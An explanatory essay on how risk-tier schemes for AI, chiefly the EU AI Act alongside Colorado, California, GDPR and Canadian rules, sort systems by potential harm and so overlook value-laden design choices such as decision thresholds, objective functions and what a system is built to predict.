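# How risk tiers for AI mistake value-laden decisions for technical ones

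## What is a risk tier, and what changes when a system is placed in one?

A risk tier is a class in a governance scheme that determines which duties apply to an automated system. Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and many companies' internal policies use tiers based on the harm a system might do, with strict duties for the top tiers and few or no duties for the bottom ones. The most prominent example is the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which puts its heaviest requirements on a tier called "high-risk". Lawmakers elsewhere have called the strict tier "high-impact", "consequential" or "significant".

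A system's risk tier determines whether, before launch, the company must compile a file of tests and risk assessments and whether anyone has a duty to consider the people the system will affect.

### Why regulators sort

No regulator has the staff to examine everything in its remit, and few legislators want a spam filter to require as much paperwork as a surgical robot. Sorting systems into risk tiers is meant to focus regulators' attention on the most likely and most serious harms, and to keep the cost of compliance in some proportion to the harm the rules might prevent.

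The practice is older than AI. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), trace the EU's use of risk back to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards. In Britain it became a general doctrine after 2004, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer asked the businessman Philip Hampton to review inspection and enforcement across 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities. Hampton's *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005) found much misdirected effort. In 2002–03 local trading standards officers made over 72,000 visits to low-risk premises, about twice as many as to high-risk ones, and 40 per cent of the high-risk premises got no visit at all. Public auditors had found a pet cemetery that inspectors visited eight times a year. Hampton recommended that every regulator base its enforcement on risk assessment and carry out no inspection without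 a reason. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory Quality* (2008) examined how five regulators were following the advice, and Black and Baldwin's *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012) described the approach as widespread in fields from finance to food.

Hampton's scheme mainly used risk ratings to decide how often a regulator visited. A shop rated low-risk still had to keep accurate scales, and an inspector who visited could still find it in breach. The AI Act goes further by using tiers to decide which duties apply, so the maker of a low-tier system has very few duties under the Act to breach.

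Any claim of proportion needs a measure, and the usual one is expected harm, which is severity multiplied by likelihood. The Act's own definition of risk combines the same two ingredients without saying how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues write out the simplest version, under the name "expected risk", as a sum over every possible harmful event E:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of the event and s(E) is its severity. If a system has a 30 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and otherwise does none, its expected harm is 300 units. The sorter compares that figure with a threshold.

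The risk estimate then depends heavily on what one counts as an event. Suppose a single recommendation on a website has a one-in-100,000 chance of hurting somebody. Each recommendation looks negligible, but a million a day would hurt about ten people daily. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media posts, each of which may affect a user's mental health only slightly. Severity is even harder to measure, because the loss of a right has no natural unit. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, conceded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not put a money value on effects on fundamental rights, and Gasiola and colleagues found no method of calculation in its later guidelines either.

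So the formula serves more to justify the tiers than to assign uses to them. Gasiola and colleagues interpret EU lawmakers as having first listed the uses that could do grave harm, then considered probability as a reason to exempt some of them. This order guards against a known weakness of expected harm, which can rate a catastrophic but very unlikely event as minimal. However, a use whose harms are individually mild may never reach the list, no matter how often they recur.

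### The four tiers of the AI Act

The European Commission presents the Act as a scheme of four levels.

| Tier | What falls in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nine practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | A ban, in some cases with exceptions |
| High-risk | Listed uses such as CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and the examination of visa applications; safety components of certain products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery | Strict duties before and after sale |
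| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes and some other generated content | Disclosure that a person is dealing with a machine or with synthetic material |
| Minimal | Everything else, for example spam filters and AI in video games | No rules for the tier |

Gasiola and colleagues don't count the transparency tier because they argue it is not a distinct level of risk. A hiring system with a chat interface could indeed be subject to both the high-risk duties and the disclosure duty.

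Software that sorts job applications, for example, is labelled high-risk in the EU. Before selling it there, its maker has to run a risk management process, which means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how serious that would be, and taking measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker also has to check the quality of the training data to limit discriminatory results, and build in logs that let someone trace a result afterwards. It must write documentation from which an authority can judge compliance, give the employer clear information, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Most systems on the list of high-risk uses also need an entry in an EU database. Once the software is on the market, the employer has to keep it under human oversight, the maker has to monitor how it performs, and both have to report serious incidents.

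The core of these duties does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

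The European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU in the bottom, minimal-risk tier. This tier has no criteria of its own and covers every system that the other tiers don't. *Risk levels*, published by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), lists personalised product suggestions and email spam filters as applications without particular risks. The Act encourages the makers of such systems to follow voluntary codes. It also requires every company that makes or uses AI to support its staff's understanding of the technology, though since the 2026 amendment no company has to guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. Data protection and discrimination law apply in every tier. But the Act doesn't require anyone to examine a minimal-risk system before launch or to record why it counts as minimal-risk.

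A legislature can instead impose requirements on the bottom tier. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they automate a decision about people, and the score places the system on one of four levels. The questionnaire has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation (Irigoyen, Daza et al., *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI Act*, 2026). Systems at Level IV need external peer review and live human override, and even those at Level I need basic documentation. The rule covers only the government's own decisions, so applying it takes much less work than it would across a whole economy.

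### Who does the sorting

EU law divides responsibility for an AI system between its provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. The law firm Orrick describes them simply as developers and users in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In the hiring example, the software company is the provider and the employer who runs applications through the product is the deployer. The applicants are third parties, people affected by a system they neither use nor operate, and they have no part in choosing its tier.

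The provider or user of a system usually decides its tier, rather than an official. This is called self-classification, and it is subject at most to later review. For instance, the maker of an exam-scoring tool compares its own product with the legal list and decides whether it is high-risk. The decision depends largely on the product's intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states.

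This arrangement saves the state a lot of work and leaves the decision to the provider, which knows the product best but also has to pay for complying with a stricter tier. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers reach a lower tier by choosing whichever interpretation of probability or severity suits them. They argue from incentives and do not measure how often this happens.

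An objective function is the quantity that designers make a system maximise or minimise, such as travel time in a navigation app. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as when a lender without income data uses an applicant's postcode. The objective function is often a proxy, because designers can rarely measure the thing they care about. Designers who want a video site to satisfy viewers, for example, may have it maximise clicks instead.

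The Act's definition of an AI system, which INNOQ's *Definitions* reproduces, covers machines that work towards "explicit or implicit objectives". But whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for and the harm it might do. Two navigation apps with the same intended purpose will normally be in the same tier, even if one minimises the driver's delay and the other minimises traffic past schools.

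### Two ways to sort wrongly

If a harmless product is placed in too high a tier, its maker bears the compliance costs of a dangerous one and may delay the product or abandon it. Small firms are hit hardest. Hampton cites OECD research in which businesses with fewer than 20 staff bore five times the regulatory burden of businesses with more than 50. Placing a system too low means that one that deserved scrutiny is released without any.

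The first error is usually easy to notice. A company that has to fill in forms for a trivial product knows what they cost and has good reason to complain to the regulator, its trade association and the press. Hampton heard from many such businesses during his review. Inspectors also leave records, so auditors could count eight visits to a pet cemetery.

The law requires no tests, logs or incident reports for a system in the bottom tier, so the evidence that it was placed there by mistake may never exist. The people harmed may not know that an automated system was involved, and the provider, who could know, gains nothing by asking for a stricter tier. Gasiola and colleagues describe how this can become circular. If someone estimates probability purely from past cases, a harm that nobody has recorded gets a probability of zero, and therefore a risk of zero, so the provider benefits from collecting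 little data.

Black and Baldwin observe that "low risk" in practice means "low priority". The label describes where an agency will spend its time, and an agency may tend to declare only as many high risks as it has the resources to manage. Once it has rated a site low-risk, it finds close monitoring hard to justify. The rating also depends on the unit of assessment. In their example, each farm that washes down its milking parlour lets a little effluent into the river. An agency that scores farms one by one will rate each of them as low-risk, but it will see a huge risk in the same facts if it scores the practice of washing down.

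Old categories can also hide risks. Hampton found a small local authority regulating health and safety at one of the largest industrial installations in southern England, because the rules classed the site as a warehouse, not a factory. The national safety regulator's role ended at the railway platform where supplies arrived. Whoever wrote the rules had not pictured a huge mechanised warehouse. The rules assigned sites to regulators rather than risk tiers, but the mistake is similar. It came to light because a review team happened to visit.

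EU lawmakers have partly guarded against this. A provider that decides a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still write up its assessment, register the system in the public database, and show the assessment to authorities if they ask. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the list at all does not have to record anything.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the systems that deserve scrutiny but burdens more of those that don't, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, whoever sorts the systems needs a criterion that correlates better with what matters, and what matters is open to dispute. Baldwin and Black, in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (2016), hold that identifying and ranking risks involves "inescapably normative and political choices".

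The AI Act defines harm broadly, covering fundamental rights such as non-discrimination as well as health and safety, which is why its high-risk list includes hiring and credit although neither is likely to injure anyone. But the tiers still sort systems by the harm they might do, and some decisions matter because they favor some people's interests over others'. For example, a navigation app that sends commuters down a residential street may be working perfectly. Nobody crashes and arguably nobody loses a right, but the drivers save a few minutes while the residents get the noise and fumes. People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether the app should do it. What happens to such a decision when systems are sorted by danger?

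## What makes a decision value-laden rather than technical?

The drivers and residents in the navigation example could accept the same traffic counts, noise readings and journey times and still want different routes. As a working test, a decision is value-laden if the people concerned could agree on all the facts, including what each option would lead to, and still reasonably disagree about what to do because the choice weighs some people's interests or some goods against others. It is technical if people who agree on the facts and the goal would all settle it the same way.

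In *Values*, a chapter on the role of science in politics, Pielke (2007) used a thought experiment to make a similar distinction between "tornado politics" and "abortion politics". In Pannell Discussions' version (*Tornado politics and abortion politics*, 2007), people with a tornado approaching must choose between the basement and a safer shelter some distance away. They all want to survive, so a good enough forecast settles the matter. No such forecast can settle whether a community should allow abortion, and each side tends to pick the facts that suit it.

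Most real disputes involve both values and facts, since people who want different things often disagree about the facts as well. The test separates the two by imagining that everyone agrees on the facts and checking whether they could still reasonably disagree about the decision. The word "reasonably" is its weak point, because no formula determines which views are reasonable. A driver who wanted the residents to suffer would also disagree with them, but few people would consider that view reasonable.

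### Three cases

A program that looks for duplicate files compares their contents bit by bit. Two files either match or they don't, so anyone looking for exact copies will accept the same answer. People might disagree about which program is faster, but they can time both.

Deciding who waits longer for a kidney is different. In the United States, the organisations that recover kidneys from deceased donors offer each one to compatible patients in a set order of priority. Some kidneys deteriorate during the search for a recipient, and nearly 30 per cent of those recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. An organisation can instead offer a kidney out of order, which may save it from going unused but passes over patients with higher priority.

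Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system that recommends when to do this. It estimates the probability p that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. They gave a cost of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence, where it may go to waste, and a cost of β to passing people over needlessly. The expected costs are then:

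staying in sequence = 1 − p

going out of sequence = β × p

Going out of sequence has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 1/(1 + β). Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which counts saving a kidney as twice as important as keeping to the order, so their system favours leaving the sequence whenever p is below two-thirds. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at one-half, and someone who thought queue-jumping twice as bad would set it at one-third. Better medical data would improve the estimate of p but would not determine β.

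The choice affects many people. In a test on kidneys outside the lowest-quality group, the most accurate model at that setting flagged 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place, but it also needlessly flagged 1,870 of the 13,612 that patients had accepted early. It is also unclear whether the gains and losses fall evenly, since earlier research found socioeconomic differences among the patients who receive out-of-sequence kidneys.

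Choosing an error threshold is harder to classify because it looks like ordinary tuning. Many detectors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are real, and engineers could set the detector in either of two ways. The table also includes a detector that never raises an alarm.

| Setting | Real cases found | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of all cases judged correctly |
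|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 60 | 40 | 100 | 98.6% |
| Lower threshold | 90 | 10 | 900 | 90.9% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

Moving to the lower threshold finds 30 more cases but raises 800 more false alarms, about 27 for each extra case found. No fact determines whether that is worth it. If the cases are tumours and a false alarm means a second scan, many people would accept the extra false alarms, though others would point to the anxiety and the longer queue for scans. If the cases are students cheating in exams, the lower threshold means accusing 800 more innocent people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses cheating detection of this kind and concludes that people can challenge a threshold on ethical grounds even when the decisions follow correctly from it.

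An engineer cannot avoid the issue by choosing the most accurate setting. Accuracy is the share of cases judged correctly, and in this example the most accurate detector is the one that never finds anything. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that ranking systems by accuracy amounts to assuming that every error is equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that assumption would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. They used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, including one devoted to fairness and accountability.

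Any threshold implies a judgment about how serious one kind of error is relative to the other. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out that, if the scores are reliable probabilities, acting on anything above 10 per cent assumes that getting a real case right matters nine times as much as getting a false one right. For a threshold t the ratio is (1 − t)/t, so the common default of 50 per cent treats the two errors as equally serious. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) recommends that default only when real and false cases are about equally common and the two errors about equally serious, and it calls the threshold "a decision parameter, not a model parameter". An engineer who keeps the default is still making a judgment about the errors, perhaps without noticing.

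Setting a threshold is therefore a value-laden choice under the agreed-facts test, at least when the errors hurt different people or hurt them in different ways. The facts determine which trade-offs are possible, and someone has to choose among them.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers were arguing about thresholds long before engineers were setting them in software. Their term for the problem is inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Many philosophers of the 1950s allowed that values influence which questions scientists study, but held that scientific reasoning itself is free of them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it can't be:

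1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

In Rudner's example of two factory tests, we would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, but much less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Convention can hide this judgment about how much certainty is enough, as when researchers adopt the usual 5 per cent significance level and with it a one-in-twenty risk of finding an effect when none exists. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not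 start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question in those terms.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise and argued that scientists should only assign probabilities and leave it to others to act on them. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The same evidence could be good enough for a vet who wants to inject pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inject children, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" cannot suit both. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, each can weigh it against how much harm a mistake would do.

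Rudner had foreseen this reply and answered that anyone who reports a probability accepts a hypothesis about what that probability is. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept those hypotheses either, but considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view that scientists only assign probabilities. That view also doesn't match scientific practice. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

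Whatever its merits for laboratories, Jeffrey's reply doesn't show that a system that acts is free of value judgments. Jeffrey keeps those judgments out of the laboratory by leaving them to the doctor and the vet, who decide how to act on the scientist's probabilities. Fraud-detection software that freezes bank accounts makes that decision itself, and whoever set its threshold has already weighed the possible outcomes, once, for every customer. Jeffrey himself holds that choosing an action rationally requires both probabilities and a view of how good or bad the outcomes would be, so his argument helps locate the value judgment in such a system rather than removing it.

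The reply works better for a system that only shows a score to a person who then decides. But Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that value judgments also enter earlier, while researchers are still producing the number. The main evidence came from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Regulators relied heavily on a 1978 experiment in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists have evaluated the same liver slides at least three times, with different results. In 1990 a panel of seven experts couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote.

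A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will tend to make dioxin look safer than it is, which puts the public at risk. One who calls them all malignant will tend to cause excessive regulation, at industry's expense. The regulator who later reads the cancer rate can't see these calls or correct for them. The same goes for the choice of model. Countries that assumed dioxin has a safe dose set permitted levels about 100 times higher than those that assumed it has none, such as the United States. For Douglas, values help to decide how much evidence to demand, but wanting something to be true is still no evidence for it.

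Philosophers still dispute the details of the argument. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's version is flawed and rebuilds the argument for scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that some formulations fail but hold that inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can resolve. For automated decisions, a modest version of the argument is enough: somebody has to set the threshold, and where they set it should depend partly on how bad each error would be.

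### Choosing what to predict

Before an engineer picks a threshold, someone has already decided what the system should predict. Researchers call this step problem formulation. It turns a loose aim, such as "find good employees", into a quantity a computer can estimate. Even a definition that sounds settled can involve a choice. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes, for example, that lenders who want to predict default must decide how many months of missed payments count as a default.

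Passi and Barocas (2019) describe one such choice in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. In 2017, one of them spent six months working on the data science team of a large American e-commerce and media company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The staff agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance, so they planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. Because few dealers shared their approval records, the team turned to credit scores instead. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of a loan, and the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above that threshold.

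The change altered who might get a loan, though it looked like a workaround for missing data. Matching would have given most applicants some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have followed whatever preferences or prejudices the dealers had shown before. The cut-off would have excluded everyone scoring below 500, but it might have led dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer. The team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either, and its choice depended much more on the availability and price of data. The company halted the project when the models did barely better than chance near the cut-off, so the case is evidence of how teams make such choices, not of harm to borrowers.

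Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software used predicted health care costs as a proxy for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on their treatment, and the software scored them as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

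*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that those figures come from only one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and that the researchers later developed a fairer and more accurate version. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a conventional validity test of the original version would have passed cost as a reliable measure, because the fault lay in treating it as a measure of need.

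The decision to predict cost was partly technical and partly value-laden. The technical part was whether cost was a good proxy for the aim. If the aim was to help the sickest patients, it was a bad one, and people who knew about the unequal access would have agreed. But a health system could also want to help the patients whose bills it had the best chance of cutting, or those who would benefit most from the care. Places on these programmes are limited, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, so each aim would give help to some patients and deny it to others. Choosing between the aims was value-laden, and whoever decided to predict cost made that choice without having to state it.

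### Is every decision then value-laden?

One objection is that the test makes every design choice value-laden. Even a programmer writing a duplicate-file finder may save time by comparing short digital fingerprints of the files, accepting a tiny chance that the program will treat two different files as the same. Somebody could object to that trade. If every design choice is value-laden, the label can't separate value-laden choices from technical ones, and a regulator who relied on it would have to examine every program.

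Decisions are better understood as more or less value-laden, depending partly on how much is at stake. Douglas exempts scientific choices that have virtually no chance of error and those where an error would affect nothing outside the research. The file finder with its fingerprints is close to the first exemption. An error is more likely with the belt buckles, but its consequences are minor.

It also matters whom a decision harms. Someone who adjusts their own spam filter has to deal with the junk it lets through and the letters it wrongly blocks, and a neighbour with different tastes can choose another setting. A lender's cut-off, by contrast, affects applicants who had no say in it. The case for outside scrutiny is much stronger when a decision harms people other than those who made it.

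Disagreements also differ in depth. Two radiologists who would accept 20 and 25 false alarms per tumour found can probably settle on a number in between. But some people think a kidney should go to whoever has waited longest, while others think it should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. These are rival ideas of fairness, and a compromise may seem unfair to both groups.

None of this produces a sharp boundary between value-laden and technical decisions, and deciding where to put one is partly a value judgment. Ranking decisions by expected harm has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the cut-off between risk tiers. A scale with file comparison at one end and kidney allocation at the other can still help a regulator decide where to look first.

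### Value-laden and high-stakes

Stakes help to determine how much a value choice matters, but they don't determine whether there is one.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Finding duplicate files | Checking that donated blood is compatible with the patient's |
| Value-laden | Setting a lift to minimise either the average wait or the longest wait | Deciding who gets the next kidney |

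An error in the blood check could kill someone, so the check deserves rigorous testing. Testing is enough because everybody agrees on what counts as a correct answer. The kidney system needs both testing and someone to justify the value of β.

The lift is a small case of the same kind. Minimising the average wait may make people on a little-used top floor wait longer, and their neighbours could know every waiting time in the building and still disagree about whether that is fair. This doesn't need a regulator, but if a company makes a similar choice for traffic across a whole city, the delays add up and may fall on the same streets every day.

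### Three forms of misclassification

A value-laden decision is misclassified when the risk tiers don't require anyone to examine the value choice in it. This happens most simply when lawmakers leave a use off their lists. If they list hiring and credit but not traffic routing, a navigation company doesn't have to tell anyone what its app minimises.

A listed use can also be exempted. For example, a provider of software that queues benefit claims for caseworkers might call this a preparatory task, since a person still decides every claim. But the order of the queue determines who waits longest for money. The European Commission uses the phrase "value judgement" when it explains which listed systems may be exempted.

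Misclassification is harder to spot when the system is already in a high tier for another reason. Software that looks for tumours in medical scans may be in a high tier because a malfunction could injure patients. Its maker could document the training data, log the results and report the error rates honestly without ever having to explain why the software accepts 27 false alarms, rather than 10 or 50, to find one more tumour.

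## How do current rules decide which automated decisions are high-risk?

Lawmakers and government agencies use five main methods to identify automated decisions that need strict treatment. None of these methods depends on whether a decision weighs some people's interests against others', though a few come close.

| Device | Example | What settles the tier | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
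| List of uses | EU AI Act, Annex III | The use the provider intends | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-component test | EU AI Act, Article 6(1) | Whether a part protects people's safety, or could endanger it by failing | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| Effect test | EU data protection law; Colorado; California | What the decision does to the person it is about | EU rule in force since 2018; Colorado's law and California's duties on automated decisions due on 1 January 2027 |
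| Scored questionnaire | Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A percentage score | Compulsory for federal departments |
| Test on single actions | Singapore's framework for AI agents | Whether an action is high-stakes, irreversible or unusual | Voluntary guidance |

### A list of uses

Under Article 6(2) of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. For example, the list includes pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance.

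A system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and the evidence for it comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents.

That could tempt a provider to describe its product vaguely. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, a tool sold for general use counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out the listed uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. A company that buys a low-tier product and uses it for a listed purpose may have to take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

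These rules deal with providers who misdescribe a use, but they don't help when a use is missing from the list. For example, a program that recommends which bus routes a city should cut appears to match no entry, even though it helps decide which neighbourhoods lose service.

The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses without new legislation. But it can only add uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. To add any other use, EU lawmakers would have to amend the Act.

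Providers do not yet have to classify anything, because the delay lawmakers agreed in July 2026 covers the Act's classification section as well as the duties. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the delay is 16 months for the listed uses, which were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, and 12 months for products. Public authorities' existing systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

### A test for safety components

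Article 6(1) deals with products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under this article if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body has to check the product before sale.

The Act originally defined a safety component as any part that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". In July 2026, the European Union amended the definition, keeping both criteria but narrowing the first, so that a part has a safety function only if its intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". Lawmakers worried that the old wording would push too many systems into the high-risk tier. They also added that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience" is not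 a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Designers can program a lift to minimise either the average wait or the longest one. Software that stops the doors from closing on someone is a safety component. Software that chooses which floor to serve next is there for service efficiency, so it counts as one only if a fault in it could hurt somebody. If people on the top floor wait longer because the designers chose to minimise the average, the lift has no fault, because it is working as designed.

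The same goes for many objective functions. Minimising time, cost or delay is performance optimisation in the ordinary sense, and in doing it designers often decide whose time or money matters most. A test for injury will usually miss that choice.

The exclusion applies only to the safety-component test, so a provider can't take a hiring tool off the Annex III list by calling it an efficiency product. However, one of the list's eight areas uses the same test. In critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic, only safety components are high-risk.

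### A test of the effect on a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, singles out automated decisions by their effects on people rather than by a list of uses or a safety test. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that "produces legal effects" concerning them or "similarly significantly affects" them. An online lender's automatic refusal of credit is a standard example. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents, with safeguards that generally include a right to human intervention. Because the article isn't tied to particular sectors, it can cover uses that nobody thought to list, but it only applies to decisions made without real human involvement.

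Two American states combine an effect test with a short list of fields. Colorado passed its first AI law, which covered "high-risk" systems, in 2024 and planned to start it in February 2026. The state later moved the start to 30 June, and the law drew a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). Legislators replaced it before it took effect. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although as of May 2026 a pending challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

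The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology that materially influences a "consequential decision". This is a decision about a person's "access to, eligibility for, selection for, or compensation for" something in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services. Setting different prices for different people also counts if it is "reasonably likely to materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" someone's access to one of those fields.

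The statute also excludes "low-stakes or routine decisions" from what counts as consequential. Its examples include routine scheduling, "administrative routing" and customer service triage. These exclusions apply only when the decision doesn't materially influence things like eligibility or price. The exclusion for advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search and content moderation has no such condition. So a system that decides who sees a job advert seems to fall outside Colorado's definition, while the EU lists targeted job advertising as a high-risk use.

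Even when a system meets Colorado's test, the company using it has fairly light duties. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), legislators dropped the 2024 version's requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments, and reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mainly concern disclosure. A company must tell people that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the technology's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects that many of the industries likely to make such decisions are exempt. Most health-care providers, for example, are exempt except when they act as employers.

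The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply when a business uses automated technology to make a "significant decision", meaning one that "results in the provision or denial of" financial services, housing, education, work or health care. The rules cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a decision falls outside the rules if a person understands the technology's output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to overrule it.

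California is stricter than Colorado in at least one respect, because companies must carry out a risk assessment before they use the technology for a significant decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). California's rules also cover the pay of independent contractors, while Colorado's cover employment only where the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. An app that sets the pay of self-employed drivers could therefore be covered in California but not in Colorado.

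All these tests depend on what a decision did to a particular person. They work well for someone who has lost a loan or a job, and give that person something to contest, but they work less well for a choice about how to treat many people at once. If a bank in Colorado refused everyone with a credit score below 600, each of them would get an explanation and perhaps a human review, but the bank wouldn't have to justify a cut-off of 600 rather than 580. The statute does compare people in one way, because an unfavourable price counts as an adverse outcome only in comparison with what "similarly situated consumers" pay, but that comparison still starts from one customer's complaint.

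Small effects spread over many people are harder still for the rules to cover, because someone who loses two minutes a day has not lost access to anything. Third parties have even less protection, because the decision is formally about someone else.

### A scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments assess a system with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, rather than matching the system to a list. They fill in the questionnaire when they begin designing the system and again before they put it into use, and they publish the final result. The May 2026 version has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in 2024. Each risk question adds points in one of six areas.

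| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of these, which takes 62 points, can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The final score as a percentage of the maximum determines the level:

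- Level I: 0 to 25 per cent
- Level II: 26 to 50 per cent
- Level III: 51 to 75 per cent
- Level IV: 76 to 100 per cent

For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If it earns enough mitigation points, its risk points fall to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts it at Level II.

The weights are themselves a value judgment. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about impact. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would score only 31 per cent, which puts it in Level II, labelled "moderate impact". A real system with such grave effects would probably score points in other areas, but it would need about 34 more points to reach Level III.

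Some of the questions in Canada's questionnaire come close to addressing the value choice. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes a request to describe "trade-offs between client interests and program objectives". Other questions cover whether some groups of clients will suffer the worst effects, how long the effects will last, and whether anyone can reverse them. A department that answers these fully has to think about who loses, and the public can read its answers.

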